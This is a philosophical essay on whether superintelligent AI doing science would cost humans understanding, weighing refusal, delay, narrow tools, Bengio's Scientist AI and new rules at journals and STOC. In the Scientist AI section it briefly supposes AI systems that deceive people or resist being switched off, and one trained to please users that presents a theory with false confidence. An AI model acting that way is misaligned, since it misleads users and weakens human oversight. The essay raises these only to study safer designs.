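Grimm thinks understanding is valuable because it is a deeper way of getting things right than merely accepting a truth. A pupil who accepts Newton's law has an accurate statement about the world in her mind, but once she grasps how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, her mind reflects the structure of the world itself. If this is why understanding is valuable, it doesn't matter who discovered the law, or whether she learned it from Newton, a schoolteacher or a superintelligence.

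On Pritchard's account, the source of understanding can matter because he treats understanding as an achievement, and an achievement has to be to the learner's credit. Grimm objects that understanding is not always to the learner's credit. When a fire chief tells someone why a house burned down, the chief is the one who worked out the cause. By contrast, a student who spends four years learning Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has overcome a serious obstacle, and that is an achievement even though she did not discover the proof.

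If the value of understanding a proof came from the obstacles a student overcame, then a superintelligence that found a way to teach her the proof in an afternoon would make her understanding less valuable. This seems wrong about the value of understanding, though it may be right about the value of studying. Hirji avoids this consequence in *Not Always Worth the Effort* by arguing that achievements are valuable because they fully exercise human capacities, of which effort of will is only one. Following an intricate argument for an afternoon could exercise a person's reason as fully as years of frustration.

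If the true theory is too complicated for people, a superintelligence could teach them a simplified one that is false in its details. Catherine Elgin argues that science already works like this. No real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, yet the law helps physicists understand real gases. On her view, people could gain real understanding from a theory that the superintelligence had no use for.

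Even a superintelligence that taught perfectly could not give people the experience of discovering something first. In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Lessing imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the search for truth, in which the searcher would always go wrong. Lessing said he would choose the left. Excellent explanations would not console someone like him, because each would answer a question he might have spent his life trying to answer.

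Few people would directly lose the experience of making discoveries. Almost everyone who understands evolution learned it from somebody else, and only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher. People could still work things out for themselves by asking the machine not to tell them the answer, just as they solve crosswords when the setter already knows the solution. Tao's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample shows how much thought can go into working out something that has already been found.

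Once a machine has made a discovery, no person can be the first to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Princess Diana's dress to show that people can value a thing for its own sake because of its history. They would value an exact copy less. Discoveries may also be valuable partly because of their history. A mathematician who solved a problem the machine had already solved might think exactly the same thoughts as a discoverer and still feel that something was missing. Her understanding would be just as good, so the value of discovering something has to be counted separately from the value of understanding it.

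### Whose understanding counts

Ross thought that a universe with more understanding in it would be a better universe, not only better for its inhabitants. This value is impersonal, and it is not obvious that only people could supply it. If it is good that there are minds that understand how nature works, then a superintelligence that understood its own discoveries might add more of this good in a year than humans had in their whole history. The loss of human understanding at the frontier of science would then be small compared with the gain.

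Heidari and Mohseni say that understanding serves human ends only if humans have it, but that is a claim about usefulness. Someone could also deny that a machine's understanding has the same intrinsic value as a human's. An AI meets Hills's criteria for understanding if it can explain a result and deal with variations, and the test that Krenn and colleagues propose requires little more. A person might think these abilities have intrinsic value only in someone who is conscious. A system that felt nothing would lack the satisfaction of having made sense of something, in which Grimm finds some real value. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, so on this view nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence's understanding would be valuable for its own sake.

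Understanding might instead be good as part of a person's life, as friendship is. If so, a machine could not understand things on her behalf, just as her brother could not have friends on her behalf. This seems the more natural reading of objective list theories of well-being, and it explains why someone might care about human understanding in particular.

The loss would be smaller for most people, who already take nearly all of science on trust. A nurse who learned from an AI tutor how vaccines, stars and earthquakes work would have gained a good deal, even if nobody could understand the newest results. Total human understanding could therefore rise while the frontier of science moved out of reach. Researchers would be the main exception, because many have built their lives around understanding what nobody has understood before.

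The remaining possibility is that a few experts' understanding is good for everyone else, as a climber's success on Everest might be. On a desire-based theory of well-being, this can be a real benefit. If a bus driver wants humanity to understand the stars, astronomers who understand them have given him something he wants. A hedonist would count only the driver's pleasure in believing that astronomers understand the stars, and the driver would feel the same pleasure if that belief were false.

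An objective-list theorist could say that a layperson shares in the astronomers' achievement. This is plausible if he contributed something, perhaps by paying taxes towards a telescope or driving the astronomers to work, but it is harder to defend if his only connection to them is that they are all human. Sports fans have no better grounds for claiming a part in their team's victories, yet it would be odd to insist that a win is not good for them at all. Still, any one person's share in the achievement is probably small.

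If people benefit from humanity's understanding of a subject even when they don't understand it themselves, it matters a great deal whether the number of human experts falls to ten or to none. A bus driver who is glad that humanity understands the stars can be just as glad with ten astronomers as with a thousand, but he loses this reason to be glad once no human understands them. On the view that understanding is good only for the person who has it, the last expert's understanding matters no more than anyone else's.

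## Whether the loss is a reason to wait, to refuse or to change science

Someone who would regret the loss of human understanding still has to decide what to do about it. The argument against superintelligence depends on its fourth premise, that the loss is serious enough to affect whether or when to build such systems. Someone who accepts this premise might want to reject superintelligence permanently, delay it, or allow only narrow tools. They might also allow it to be built but change how scientists work with it.

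### Refusing for good

Few opponents of superintelligence give human understanding as their main reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, oppose it because they expect it to cause human extinction. The same year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition. The statement lists dangers including economic obsolescence, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", and extinction, but not the loss of understanding. The prohibition could end once the public wanted superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, so the signatories are asking for a delay of unknown length.

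Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human* to explain why people should "close the gates to AGI and superintelligence". His essay centers on human agency, but mostly because he expects such systems to take power from the people who build them. Bill McKibben's *Enough* (2003) comes closer to rejecting a technology for reasons other than danger. McKibben opposed genetic engineering of humans and advanced robotics partly because he thought they would take the meaning out of human effort even if they worked.

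In *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, Abbes and Miller (2026) compare AI's arrival to an occupation by a foreign power and ask whether mathematicians must become "mere advisers to the LLMs and their corporate overlords". Their complaint is about who controls mathematics. It applies to today's models, but would have much less force against a superintelligence that mathematicians ran themselves.

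We can test whether the loss of understanding is enough reason by itself to refuse superintelligence by assuming that superintelligence would be safe. Refusing it would then lead to deaths it could have prevented. Even Heidari and Mohseni, who defend human understanding as an aim of science, begin by imagining an oracle that gives correct answers without reasons, and write, "Most of us would use its answers, and we should."

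Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose superintelligent science would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that each takes 20 years from a person's life. Refusing it would then mean losing 20 million years of life annually, or about 21 hours for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. By this rough calculation, refusal would be justified only if keeping human understanding at the frontier of science were worth at least 21 hours of life a year to the average person.

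That sacrifice isn't absurd, and some people would make it gladly. But it grows with what superintelligence can do, and supporters expect superintelligence to eliminate far more than a tenth of one disease. People lose roughly 2.8 billion years of healthy life to illness and injury each year. If superintelligence halved that, refusing it would mean giving up an average of about two months of healthy life per person each year. Hardly anyone would give up that much so that someone could understand the newest physics. The loss would also be uneven, since a child with leukaemia might lose seventy years and a healthy mathematician none.

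People using weaker AI would eventually find some of the same cures, so refusing superintelligence would mean losing only part of its benefit. But refusing would also mean losing some understanding, because a superintelligence that taught well could explain things that people would never have worked out. Anyone who wants to refuse permanently for the sake of understanding therefore has to show that no way of living with superintelligence would preserve it, and the experience of 2026 does not show that.

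### Waiting for explanations to catch up

Delay does less harm than refusal because the cures still come. In the cancer example, a million more people die for each year of waiting. Waiting lets people keep a choice that they might not be able to recover once a superintelligence exists. But the deaths are permanent too, so irreversibility is a reason both for and against waiting.

Some mathematicians already defend delay on a small scale. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and fourteen colleagues advise mathematicians to consider, when choosing AI tools, whether protecting the values of their subject "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Such a delay is easy to accept for most theorems, because it is unlikely to lead to anyone's death.

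People can explain more when they have time. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, almost certainly no fast algorithm can get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked towards a proof for years. On the night of the release, she texted her husband, Scott Aaronson, that the paper felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The next day Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the released proofs.

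About four weeks later she could teach this one. She had studied it with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, as well as Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson reports that she gave two whiteboard talks on it at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, then agreed to give them in Austin. The Austin talk was to spend one hour reviewing known ideas and a second describing the new construction.

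If five experts spent a month on each of the 372 problems in that release, the work would take 155 person-years. That is one year for 155 mathematicians, provided that the right specialists exist and no new results arrive. But Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts thirteen famous open problems solved in 2026, all with the help of AI, compared with about three a year from 2015 to 2025.

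Delaying superintelligence would not stop this, because the systems that produced these results are not superintelligent. To clear the backlog, companies would have to release results more slowly, or people would have to get much better at explaining them. OpenAI could have released thirty results a month without delaying any new model.

The better case for waiting is that researchers may find general methods of explanation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano conjectures that every surprising phenomenon in a computation has a good explanation. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) adds that such explanations may also be efficient to find, and that finding them for neural networks would be a major advance in making AI safe. If he is right, a delay would have a definite research goal that people who care about safety would share. But an explanation can be good in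 his sense and still be too long for a person to read, in which case a delay would produce better explanations only for machines.

People who want a delay for this reason should say in advance what would end it. They could take a random sample of each year's AI discoveries and find out, a year later, what proportion of outside specialists could use them to solve new problems without AI. If the proportion rose while AI became more capable, explanation would be catching up. If it kept falling despite ten years of serious work on explaining the discoveries, more waiting would be hard to justify on these grounds. Results from today's AI may be a poor guide to those of a superintelligence, so a trend across several generations of AI would be better evidence than any single score.

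### Building only narrow tools

Many people who oppose superintelligence would still allow powerful AI for particular tasks. Aguirre, for example, objects to systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy, and recommends building tools instead. AlphaFold would be acceptable on this view, and it is the first example of specialised scientific AI in Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026). But AlphaFold is opaque, and tools like it could leave many fields with excellent predictions and no theory.

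The restriction could even worsen the loss of understanding, because a general system can answer questions about its results. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. A narrow theorem-prover might have produced the same proof but been unable to answer her question.

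A defender of narrow tools can reply that people would still choose the questions and assemble the theory. The biologists who discovered how Tmem81 helps to join sperm and egg took one prediction from AlphaFold and did the rest themselves. Jedlička thinks that with AI agents, by contrast, the scientist's role can shrink to setting an objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Narrow tools still need people who know the field well enough to see which prediction would be useful and where it fits.

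This is a good reason to prefer them, although its strength depends on how many steps of the research the tools cover. If one tool chose hypotheses, another designed experiments and a third interpreted the data, scientists might need little understanding to connect them. Regulators would also struggle to define the limits of a tool. Jedlička notes that the boundary between AI assistants and AI agents is already blurring.

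### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants AI to keep general scientific ability but not have agency. He and his colleagues described such a system, "Scientist AI", in 2025, and he founded a non-profit called LawZero to develop it. The system would only try to explain what people have observed and answer their questions, without pursuing goals in the world.

The design has two parts. One proposes theories and gives higher probabilities to those that are simple and fit the data. The other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose doctors ask whether a new drug will help a patient with kidney disease. Two theories of how the drug works fit the trial data equally well, but one implies an 80 per cent chance that it will help her and the other implies 20 per cent. If the theories are equally simple, the system should answer 50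 per cent, and it could suggest an experiment to find out which theory is wrong. A system trained to please its users might pick one theory and present it confidently.

Bengio's main aim is safety. He thinks a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off, and he would use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. His design should also help human understanding, because it produces explicit theories that people can examine, whereas anything AlphaFold has learned about folding is spread through millions of numbers.

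But even the simplest theory that fits the data could be too long for anyone to follow. The part that answers questions would be a large neural network, so people might not be able to see how it got from the theories to an answer of 50 per cent. Removing an AI's goals does not make it a good teacher. As with any other system, someone would have to train it to explain things to people and then test whether those people had learned anything.

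### Rules for science when AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni would let society use what AI discovers but change what counts as finished science. Their framework, from October 2026, treats "durable, collective human understanding" as an aim that science cannot give up. They divide understanding into three abilities:

- comprehension, which is being able to explain a claim, its assumptions, the methods behind it and its limits;
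- critical assessment, which is being able to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary;
- capability retention, which is being able to carry on the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

They think people will often be able to comprehend AI's results, and that heavy reliance on AI more readily erodes the other two. A pharmacologist might follow an AI's account of a drug and still not know how to challenge that account, or what to do if the company withdrew the system.

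Under their test, scientists may delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the result independently, and will keep the skills to do so. People must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. An AI could therefore propose a thousand drugs, but a named researcher would choose which to pursue and explain why. AI could do most of the work of checking that results reproduce. Students would do each task themselves until they were competent, and could then delegate more.

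The drug in the earlier example would still reach patients as soon as it had passed its trials. The claim that it works would be recorded as "verified" in the scientific record, and as "understood" only once people could explain, defend and contest it. Anyone whose argument relied on a finding that nobody understood would have to say so. Researchers would try to explain the most important findings first, such as those that many others depend on or that would do serious harm if they were wrong. In exceptional cases, scientists could go ahead without understanding the research as it was done, but only if the public or its representatives openly agreed. The results would then get priority for explanation.

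This forgoes far fewer cures than refusal or delay does. It still has a cost, as Heidari and Mohseni concede, because money spent explaining a drug that already works cannot be spent finding the next one.

Their practical reason for accepting the tradeoff is that an AI system's record of accuracy is not enough. They argue that until people can independently confirm the system's reliability and aims, checking it requires humans who understand the science.

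Clinical trials and proof checkers such as Lean can expose errors in findings that nobody understands. People must understand how these checks work, but that requires much less than understanding every finding. They need to understand the finding itself when they cannot test it independently, or when they have to notice that a test has left something out. This is a good reason to explain the riskiest findings first, but a weak reason to explain all of them.

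Heidari and Mohseni's own paper is a small trial of their rules. Heidari discloses that the wording of their central definition and test came from Claude's suggestions, and that Claude drafted several passages from points the two of them supplied. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim without Claude. Colleagues can check this by questioning them. They also admit that their recommendations are not enough, because AI companies are not bound by the norms of the scientific community.

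The Leiden Declaration illustrates this weakness. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and 2,616 people have signed it. In June 2026, Alper and colleagues suggested that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs. In November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a description that experts could follow.

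### Making authors explain their work

Scientific communities have more power over their own conferences and jobs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that such authors would give talks but be unable to answer basic questions about their papers.

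Authors may now submit at most five papers to STOC, under their own names. For each paper, at least one author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, and a paper with no video counts as withdrawn.

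The only result so far is the number of submissions. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee thought reasonable to expect. The limit of five papers did not prevent a large increase, although there might have been more submissions without it. The organisers will announce their decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the videos exposed authors who did not understand their work.

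Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, but warns that it may disadvantage non-native English speakers. A recorded talk shows that someone can explain a result in their own words, which is on Hills's list, but it is a limited test because the author can rehearse it and nobody can ask what would happen if one assumption changed.

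A job interview can include that question. A group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to examine candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for instance through a blackboard talk or a longer mathematical interview. In their statement, which Fortnow (2026) quotes in *How Will We Judge?*, they also ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations.

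The limit on papers is less novel than the questioning. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already judge applicants on about three papers, and that Britain's national evaluation of universities works on the same principle. But a committee that reads three papers carefully can now judge only how good the papers are, and no longer what the candidate knows.

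In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October go further and recommend that the profession stop placing most value on being the first to prove something, especially when AI can supply the argument with little work. They would also give credit for turning a verified machine proof into mathematics that people can read. These recommendations have not yet produced results, but if departments adopt them, they could do more than the videos, because a young mathematician could then build a career on explaining a proof like the one Moshkovitz studied.

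### Whether people could recover what they had lost

Alper and colleagues fear that automation could cause broader understanding of mathematics to be "permanently lost". A single unexplained result can be recovered, because people can return to the proof or the data fifty years later. Whole subjects have recovered too. Invariant theory was a large part of nineteenth-century algebra, but few people worked on it by the 1920s. David Mumford revived it in geometry in the 1960s, though he had living teachers in neighbouring subjects.

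The loss would become much harder to reverse if there were no experienced people left to teach. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, thinks it plausible that about 250,000 living people have doctorates in mathematics. Suppose universities stopped training new mathematicians today. If careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, half of today's mathematicians would have retired after twenty years and the last after forty. Until then they could train successors, but afterwards students would have only books, recordings and AI to learn from.

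A superintelligence might teach those students better than any human supervisor could. People could then reverse the loss whenever they wished, even a century later. They would have to judge its lessons without a human expert, though experiments and formal proofs would catch some mistakes. They would also have to want to learn, and a society that had managed without human scientists for two generations might see no reason to train any.

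Universities are still hiring computer science theorists, but Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that many are cutting back or freezing this hiring. It lists visa policy, weak finances and falling numbers of young people as causes, along with AI, and predicts that the strongest candidates will still find good positions. Litt, who described how human understanding of mathematics could stall, expects mathematicians to avoid that outcome.

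Keeping enough trained people would be a far smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. About nine million people work as researchers worldwide. Paying one in a hundred of them $150,000 a year to learn, teach and explain what AI finds would cost about $13.5 billion, less than one per cent of what the world spends on research and development. They could take over some of the work if a system failed, and train others if people later regretted relying on AI. They would have to do research as well as read about it, since people lose skills they do not use. The mathematicians at Harvard similarly recommended keeping ways to contribute that do not depend on AI.
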